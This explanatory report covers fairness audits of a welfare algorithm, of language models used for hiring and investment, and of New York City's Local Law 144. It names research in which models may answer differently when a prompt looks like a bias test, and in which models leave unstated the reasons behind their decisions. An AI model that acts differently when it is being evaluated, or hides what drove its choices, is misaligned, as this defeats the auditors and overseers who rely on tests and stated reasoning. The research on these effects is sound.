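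### Reactions to the failure

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council the pilot would end. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate, but wanted about another year to improve it. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, now says Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

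Critics, including a council that represents welfare recipients, had objected before anyone saw the results. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, argued in a letter that reweighing by nationality might leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. The worse results for parents suggest that this concern was justified. He also argued more broadly that a city should not use data about past behaviour to judge what its residents will do. No bias test could resolve that objection, even if the pilot had produced equal error rates.

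Others thought stopping was too easy. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out to Pulitzer Center that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. The AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on bias in the caseworkers' process but has postponed it several times.

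It is unclear whether the model was worse than the caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process and that the city could therefore no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city knew that the model's errors were unequal in 2023 but not whether caseworkers would have done better with the same applications.

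Stopping the pilot can still count as a success for auditing. Amsterdam had decided what it would measure, tried the model on a limited number of people, kept checking after the encouraging early results, and acted on the bad ones. If it had relied only on its pre-launch test, it might have used Smart Check for years believing it was fair. Other agencies did less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias.

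But the success only prevented further harm from the model. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and some people were wrongly investigated during the pilot. An audit can give a city good reason to reject a tool without making the alternative any fairer, and here applicants went back to a process with known biases.

### Checking each decision, and checking again

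An auditor should measure outcomes at the level where someone makes a decision about a person. In hiring, that means each position, and Bana advises employers to contractually require vendors to report selection rates by position and group. Pymetrics's own documentation, quoted in the report by Wilson and colleagues, describes testing every combination of position and location separately, but the published pooled analysis did not include this step.

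Companies and agencies also need to keep measuring fairness after launch. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that recalculates fairness measures as decisions arrive and warns the user when a gap exceeds a limit they have set. The user can look at the whole history or only a recent period, so that years of old results don't hide a new problem.

Researchers examined Google Play Store's moderation decisions from December 2025, which EU law requires the company to report. Software handled more than 90% of the Italian and English cases throughout the month. For German, the daily share often fell below 80% but rose to nearly 100% at weekends. An audit that reported only a monthly average would have missed this pattern. The figures don't show whether automated decisions were worse than human ones, but an auditor could use them to decide which decisions to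 examine.

Some measures are much easier to monitor than others. Selection rates need no labels. The false positive share that Amsterdam chose needs labels only for the people the model flags, and investigators already produce those. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were sound, which nobody learns unless staff check some of them. Bana recommends a similar check for hiring, in which an employer could advance a small random sample of the candidates its software rejects and see how they perform. A city that did this for welfare would be investigating people it had no reason to suspect, so it would have to weigh better information against the burden on them.

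Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If an agency runs a fresh test every week at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if its system treats everyone equally. The agency can correct for the number of tests, as Bommasani and colleagues did across positions, or require a gap to persist before acting. Both approaches delay the response to a real problem, so more people may suffer harm.

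A warning is useful only if someone has to act on it. In Amsterdam, an official had the authority to end the pilot and did. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics also had a rule to withdraw and replace any model that failed a re-test on real applicants. The records from 2018 to 2022 do not show whether the company missed the gaps at the 82 positions or found them and replaced the models after thousands of people had applied.

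## How are language models audited when they judge people?

Amsterdam's Smart Check scored each welfare applicant on 15 fixed characteristics, and the city could compare the system's flags with investigators' findings. A language model that screens job applicants reads a CV as free text and writes an answer, so an auditor needs a different kind of test.

### Why toolkits built for tables fit poorly

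A CV lacks the data columns that AI Fairness 360 relies on, but it may reveal an applicant's race or sex through a name, a pronoun or a club membership. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that language models could infer race from a college affiliation and treat applicants differently because of it, so deleting the name is not enough.

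The prompt is also part of the system. An employer who tells a model to accept only the top 10% of candidates has a different screening tool from one who asks for everyone qualified, even if both use the same model. Answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Auditors often set the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) that this does not make answers fully repeatable.

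Auditors often have no true label to compare with a model's judgment. Nobody knows how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and an invented applicant has no job performance to measure. Auditors in these cases can't calculate false positive rates, so they check whether equally qualified applicants get the same answer. Yashwant and colleagues point out that AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas are not designed for such matched data. An auditor who enters two versions of one CV as two unrelated people loses much of the precision that matching provides.

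### Matched CVs

The correspondence test, which economists developed to test human employers, suits language models well. The auditor sends each version of a CV to the model in a separate query with the same instructions.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models using about 6,000 real US job advertisements. For each advertisement, they made four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told the models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

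Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer reveal no difference. Among 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an imbalance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts, and the result is 186. A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

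### How many queries does a five-point gap need?

Suppose a model accepts only the first name in 10% of pairs and only the second name in 5%. The gap, g, is 5 points, and the share of pairs with different answers, d, is 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs roughly this many pairs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g² = 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.0025 ≈ 470

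With matched pairs of CVs, an auditor needs 940 queries to detect a five-point gap in acceptance rates. Without matching, comparing rates of 50% and 55% would take about 1,560 CVs per group, or 3,120 queries. A one-point gap needs 25 times as many pairs as a five-point gap, or nearly 12,000, if the share of pairs with differing answers stays the same. If the auditor makes 36 comparisons and corrects strictly for false alarms, detecting a five-point gap takes about 980 pairs per comparison.

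The formula assumes that every pair provides independent evidence. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) warns that repeated queries to one model are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of calls. If an auditor has m results for each pair of CVs and their correlation is ρ, the effective sample is the total number of results divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Testing 20 pairs of CVs 25 times each gives 500 results, but if ρ is 0.5, the effective sample is only about 38. Money is therefore better spent on more CVs and names than on more repeats.

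### What does a name signal besides race?

A name can also suggest education, income or citizenship, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. A model that treats two names differently may therefore be responding to social class as well as race. Using many names makes it less likely that one unusual name will decide the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. But using more names does not separate the effects of race and class if the names typical of one group also suggest lower incomes.

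Auditors can signal race in other ways, and the choice affects the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts in which people asked for medical, legal or salary advice. They signalled race through a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement such as "User is a Black male".

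The researchers measured how much each signal changed the model's answers from one prompt to the next. The changes had a correlation of about 0.98 when they used the same kind of signal for Black and white users, but only about 0.66 when they used different signals for the same race. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals made the answers more favourable to Black users and others less favourable. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six signals across seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), and they also warn against drawing conclusions from a single signal. An audit that varies only names supports conclusions only about names, so auditors need a different test for applicants who write in dialect.

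### Do artificial prompts predict real use?

Karvonen and Marks first gave models short hiring prompts with an instruction not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then kept the instruction but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or a requirement to accept only the top 10%. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points.

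The format of the question may matter too. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to judge appeals for financial help. The models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants over white ones when rating appeals one at a time, but put Asian claimants slightly behind white ones when ranking appeals side by side. The study also asked the models to divide $10,000. When the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, most models split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. The gap was $121 when the appeals also told different stories, which made the test less obvious.

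One explanation is that models behave better when a prompt looks like a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran investigated this with five newer models in hiring, lending and medical triage. The models always ranked four otherwise identical applications equally when only the names differed, but also when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When the researchers asked the models what the requests were for, 89% of the answers described a bias test, whether the applications differed in race or in a hobby. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models ranked the applications equally because they recognised a test or because equal ranking is the sensible answer when applications are otherwise identical.

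Vohra and Ravikiran did not find Lukk's reversal between rating and ranking. However, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. An auditor who always listed white candidates first could mistake this order effect for racial bias.

None of these experiments used a real employer's system, so they cannot show which artificial prompt best predicts real decisions. The safest course is to test the employer's own prompt with the kind of CVs it receives and in the format it uses.

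### Why do the results conflict?

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested how three embedding models, which turn text into numbers for comparison rather than writing answers, matched CVs to jobs. According to Keita and colleagues, the models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. Later audits of models that write answers have often found the opposite.

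*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) looked for traits that changed a model's decision but were rarely cited in its written reasoning. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The table compares the paper's hiring results with four others.

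| Source | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, models from 2024 on | Phone interview | Black and female names favoured by up to 3.0 and 5.8 points, or no clear gap |
| Arcuschin and colleagues, seven models | Interview | Black and female candidates favoured by about 3 to 5 points where a gap appeared |
| Karvonen and Marks, realistic prompts | Interview | Black and female candidates favoured by up to 12 points |
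| Keita and colleagues, five models | Salary estimate | Men given 1.0% to 2.8% more |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, five models | Rating, yes-or-no decision, ranking | No gap survived correction for the number of tests |

A model can shortlist women more often and still suggest lower pay for them, so the salary result is consistent with the interview results. Lukk describes an earlier audit of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 that found this combination. An employer that uses a model for both shortlisting and salary suggestions needs to audit both uses.

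Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 realistic CVs, varying descriptions as well as names, so that men's versions included words like "decisive" where women's had words like "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it described a senior expert. Where the effect was clear, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the full gap. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, from 2023 and 2024, so the study is weaker evidence about current models than its date suggests.

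Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023. Newer models also differ from each other. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models from nine companies on stereotyped phrases and moral dilemmas, and found that the favoured gender and the size of the bias varied widely. Because language models do not all favour the same gender, an employer cannot rely on an audit of a different model.

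### One audit, three rounds

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) studied how long an audit of a language model remains accurate. Models acted as venture capitalists, read a short start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Each comparison used the same pitch but changed the founder's name and university.

The audit combined 36 names with six universities. The names were half female and half male, and came from six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The audit tested each of the 216 combinations 25 times, making 5,400 calls per model and pitch.

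In September 2025, Facchini tested four models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. The second round, a year later, covered six models, including one from Anthropic. In the third, in October 2026, six models judged six different pitches. The three rounds used 248,400 calls over 13 months.

By the second round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service. The prompts were identical to those of 2025, but the average bonus for an elite university had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, and a preference for French over White American names had disappeared. In a joint test of nine effects, including gender, origin and university, the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). No single change was statistically significant once Facchini treated the 36 names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent observations.

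The other companies' 2025 models had to be compared with their successors. The table shows how much more money the models gave, on average, to founders from elite universities.

| Provider | Model tested in September 2025 | Successor tested in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €16,950 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

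The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs with the original pitch, and in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch tested in October. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor did so 33 percentage points more often. But among founders who received money, the elite bonus shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who checked only the size of investments would have concluded that the bias had faded.

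*Prestige over merit* (2025) reports similar results from peer review, where models strongly favoured papers from highly ranked institutions and showed smaller gender effects. University prestige is not a protected attribute, and Facchini does not claim the preference is unfair, but uses it as a bias large enough to track over time.

### Does audit evidence expire?

Facchini argues that a whole class of models can share a bias, but that evidence of it applies only to the model tested, on the date of the test. The DeepSeek figures support this. The overall funding rates and gaps imply that the older model funded about 62% of founders from elite universities and 56% of others, a ratio of 0.89. Its successor funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. If university were a protected attribute, the older model would have passed the four-fifths rule and its successor would have failed.

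The evidence for silent change is weaker. GPT-4.1 funded every founder in both years, so its ratio stayed at exactly 1. Facchini did not record which model actually answered in 2025, and formed the main hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds. Facchini also reran each model only once, which is not enough to measure ordinary variation between runs.

That variation could be large. Between September and October 2026, the elite bonus from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000, though the model's name stayed the same. Facchini can't tell whether Anthropic changed something or the two runs simply differed. If the runs simply differed, the September result was always less reliable than it looked, rather than outdated by October.

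Providers' documents give customers little protection against either kind of change. No provider's contract guaranteed a stable model, and stated notice periods for withdrawing a standard model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice but gave three for a model in the study. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8 in October 2026 and announced this in its changelog.

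Facchini proposes that every answer record the model version that produced it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit. Both ideas are sensible, but they would have missed the change in Claude, because its recorded version stayed the same and only a repeat test revealed the change.

A third proposal, to audit a provider's successive models as a class, would help with persistent biases such as the preference for elite universities. It would work less well for racial bias. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models first favoured white names, then Black names, and then showed no clear gap. How long an audit's findings remain valid therefore depends on the finding. The finding that these models favour elite graduates still held after 13 months, but the euro amounts and the DeepSeek ratio no longer did.

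### Getting more from fewer queries

Frequent audits are easier to run if each needs fewer queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method that chooses the most informative queries. BAFA estimates how much a model's AUC differs between two groups. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, such as a hateful comment above a harmless one in hate speech detection.

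In BAFA, the auditor starts with a large collection of texts whose correct labels and groups are known, and queries the audited model on a small sample. The auditor then trains two small language models to reproduce the answers so far, one with the largest gap between groups that those answers allow and the other with the smallest. The true gap probably lies between the two. Next, the auditor queries the audited model on the texts where the two small models disagree most, since those answers will rule out the most possibilities, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

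BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error down to 0.02 for a hate speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased. Ordinary stratified sampling, which draws from each group in fixed proportions, needed 5,956. This 41-fold reduction is the best case. When GPT-4.1 mini guessed people's occupations from their biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, they needed 148 and 212 respectively, but that target is of little use here because the real gap was only 0.02 to 0.045.

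BAFA uses fewer queries but more computing power, because it retrains its imitations after every batch. It also requires true labels, so it suits audits of hate speech detection better than audits of hiring. Arcuschin and colleagues use a simpler method for matched CVs. They test in stages and stop once a result is clear or unlikely to become significant, which saves about a third of the queries.

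### Tools for auditing text

Most tools for this work are research methods or code that an auditor has to adapt.

| Tool | What it measures | Main requirement or limit |
|---|---|---|
| FairFund-Bench, by Lukk | Gaps in ratings, rankings and money awarded, and whether they persist across formats | Covers appeals for aid; other uses need new texts |
| CV-matching audit, by Yashwant and colleagues | Nine measures, including changes in score, rank and shortlisting between versions of a CV | A language model writes the CVs, so someone must check them |
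| Bias-finding pipeline, by Arcuschin and colleagues | Traits that change decisions but that the model rarely cites | The model must write out its reasoning |
| BAFA, by Hartmann and colleagues | Difference in AUC between groups | Labelled texts and considerable computing power |

The bias-finding pipeline is the only one of the four that does not require the auditor to choose the traits in advance. A second language model reads sample cases, suggests traits that might matter, and writes versions of the cases with and without them. The pipeline found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that earlier manual tests had not covered. It can also produce odd cases, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

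Auditing software still depends heavily on tables, and a newer hiring tool, the AI Bias Firewall, is an example. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes how the tool resets an applicant's protected attributes and their proxies to those of the advantaged group, then checks whether the decision changes. Barach tested it on the Adult census data and COMPAS, where protected attributes have their own columns. To run the same test on a CV, an auditor would first have to find every phrase that hints at those attributes.

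## Do laws that require bias audits work?

Companies, cities and researchers chose to carry out most of the audits described so far. New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", software that employers and employment agencies use to assess people for jobs or promotion. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, so researchers and state auditors have had time to check what the law achieved.

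### What Local Law 144 requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows an employer to use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The employer must then publish a summary that includes the rates, the ratios and the number of people whose group is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify applicants who live in the city, though a general notice on its careers page is enough.

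An auditor is not independent if they work for the employer or vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, so these are second-party audits. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool recommends women half as often as men can publish the ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it. Discrimination law still applies, but a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the local version. The audit has to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not age, disability or other attributes. Employers must tell applicants how to request a reasonable accommodation, such as one for a disability, but applicants have no general right to have a person assess them instead.

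### Who decides whether a tool is covered

Software counts as an automated employment decision tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's score, ranking or classification alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

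An employer would need an audit if it gave the software's score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview, and gave experience and education 30% each. A second employer using the same software would not need one if it weighted the three factors equally and never let the score overrule the others. Applicants cannot see these weights, and recruiters may not follow them consistently. This narrow definition of when an audit is required was one of the main subjects of comments at a public hearing in January 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023).

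The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position, so an employer does not need an audit to use software that searches a bank of CVs and invites some people to apply. The searches that Galdón-Clavell studied in Barcelona might fall outside a law like this.

### Looking for the audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a determined jobseeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of 511, mostly companies that hired Cornell graduates, so the sample represents professional jobs better than shop or warehouse work.

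| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might not know about the law. It might also have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it, or commissioned one and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether the lack of a published audit is a violation. The 18 published audits would represent 90% of the employers using covered tools if there were 20 of them, but only 9% if there were 200.

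When the researchers followed up by email, 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had chosen not to use its automated tools for jobs in New York City, although it used them elsewhere. That decision was an effect of the law, but it doesn't show whether the company treated applicants more fairly as a result. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

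Employers have reasons to keep an unfavourable audit private. Publishing a low impact ratio might provide evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Several auditors said in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed an audit with impact ratios below 0.8 before their search began. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

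### What the published audits contain

In an 18-month search, Gerchick and colleagues found 44 audit reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 separate audits. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though the law's definition may not cover much of that software.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, rather than men and women overall. This supports the decision to require both racial and combined comparisons.

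Wright and colleagues had found nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, or 2.3%. That figure counts ratios, while the later finding counts audits with at least one low ratio, so the two don't contradict each other. An audit that reports every category has about 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being low, 42% of such audits would contain at least one. The remaining difference could be due to the larger and later sample. Neither figure estimates how common low ratios are across all hiring tools, because employers can choose whether to publish.

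The reported ratios are also less reliable than they look. The law divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 50% of Asian applicants, 40% of white applicants and 34% of Black applicants. The correct ratio for Black applicants is 34/50, or 0.68. An auditor who compares everyone with white applicants will report 1.25 for Asian applicants and 0.85 for Black applicants, which hides an apparent violation of the four-fifths rule.

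For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers seldom use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and these are 70 men and 30 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, which the audit would not have to report.

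Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs. Pooling can hide disparities at individual positions, as it did with pymetrics. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by HireVue appeared to share results from the same underlying analyses.

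Auditors may use "test data" instead of real records if they judge that there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports used test data, for which DCWP sets no requirements. In some cases, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so a large sample of them will show nearly equal results across groups, however the tool treats real applicants.

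Most of the audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and DCWP prohibits auditors from inferring race from names and addresses. The job or position was unclear in 62% of the audits, and 86% did not give the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to publish that date.

### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the Comptroller's December 2025 report concluded that the city had not designed or implemented an effective system.

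DCWP had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. Even a working helpline would have had limited value, because DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer never disclosed it.

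The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. One company could have several violations, so fewer than 17 companies may have been involved. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

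DCWP took the companies in its sample from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. By checking them, DCWP could find bad audits but not employers that had ignored the law completely.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so stricter enforcement would probably bring their firm more business.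 But their account of the main findings matches those in the two law-firm publications.

Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. In autumn 2026, Levine set out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. These changes address the lack of enforcement but do not alter the definition or the measures.

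### How other laws differ

Few other laws combine an outside audit with published results.

| Law | Who tests for bias | Are results published? | What happens after a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Auditor hired by the employer or vendor | Yes, in summary | Nothing under this law |
| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | No testing required | No | Discriminatory effect is itself a violation |
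| Connecticut, Senate Bill 5 | No testing required | No | Discrimination law applies, and testing may count as evidence |
| EU AI Act, hiring systems | The provider | No | The provider must correct the system |
| EU Digital Services Act | Auditor hired by the platform | Yes | The platform must act or explain why not |

Illinois takes almost the opposite approach to New York. Since January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. But it does not require an audit to find out whether a tool has that effect. Employers must also tell people that they use AI, although as of June 2026 officials had postponed work on the detailed notice rules.

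Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027 and requires detailed notices instead of audits. Courts and the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when judging a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, though a test that finds bias could presumably help the person suing.

Colorado's AI act of 2024, in its original form, required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. Companies could do these assessments themselves. Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026.

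The EU AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but they can normally certify a hiring system without an outside auditor. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to make such duties more concrete. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring.

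The Digital Services Act has the most demanding audit rules of the five laws in the table, though it covers online platforms, not employers. The European Commission decides which platforms and search engines are very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), so a company cannot avoid an audit by interpreting the definition itself. Each very large service must pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The audit covers the company's legal duties, including how it assesses risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. A firm that sold the company related services in the previous year cannot be its auditor. The auditor must give an overall opinion, and if it isn't fully positive, the company has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so.

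These audits test whether a platform meets its obligations and don't require impact ratios for every group. The platform also still chooses its auditor. The rules therefore show how a law can define who is covered and require a response, but are not a ready-made model for measuring bias in hiring.

### The federal retreat

Local Law 144 relies partly on other laws to create consequences for employers with poor audit results. An employer that publishes a low impact ratio might expect questions from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In April 2024, the EEOC and other federal agencies declared in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing civil rights laws apply to automated systems.

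A year later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Under this rule, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Impact ratios are evidence of such effects. The order cannot repeal the rule, which Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act, and people can still sue. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the rule is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated decisions.

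The retreat lowers the risk of a federal investigation, so employers may have less to fear from publishing a bad audit result but also less reason to fix the tool. For tools used in New York, more of the pressure to fix them would then have to come from private lawsuits and from state and city agencies.

### Do weak audits do harm?

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it makes an untested system look safe. When Local Law 144 took effect, news reports said companies would have to prove that their hiring software wasn't sexist or racist, which the law has never required. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit based only on test data displayed every result in green. Gerchick and colleagues also found an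 auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, but they found no published case where it had declared a failure.

The people most likely to be misled are probably employers choosing a product, and journalists and politicians who assume the law has dealt with the problem. Jobseekers seldom see the audits, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The harm is plausible, but nobody has measured how many employers bought a tool because of a reassuring audit.

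Defenders can reply that this criticism is possible only because the law made employers publish something. Gerchick and colleagues could find impossible ratios, repeated results and random data because the reports were public. They combined the figures into an open dataset, and the state auditors examined companies that researchers had listed. When a company commissions an audit voluntarily, as pymetrics did in 2020, outsiders can see the results only if the company agrees to publish them.

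This reply is a good argument for publication but a weaker defence of the law as written. The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the reports, and some employers and auditors replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team could verify its data. Publication has also done little to show whether hiring became fairer, because researchers don't know which employers use covered tools and don't have comparable results for the same tools over time.

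### Designing a better law

The strongest evidence is against letting employers decide privately whether the law covers them. A law could apply to any software that scores, ranks or filters applicants, regardless of how much weight an employer says it gives the result. It could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses such software. A regulator could then investigate a false declaration, whereas a missing audit currently doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly requires providers to register systems they consider exempt from its high-risk rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping this requirement.

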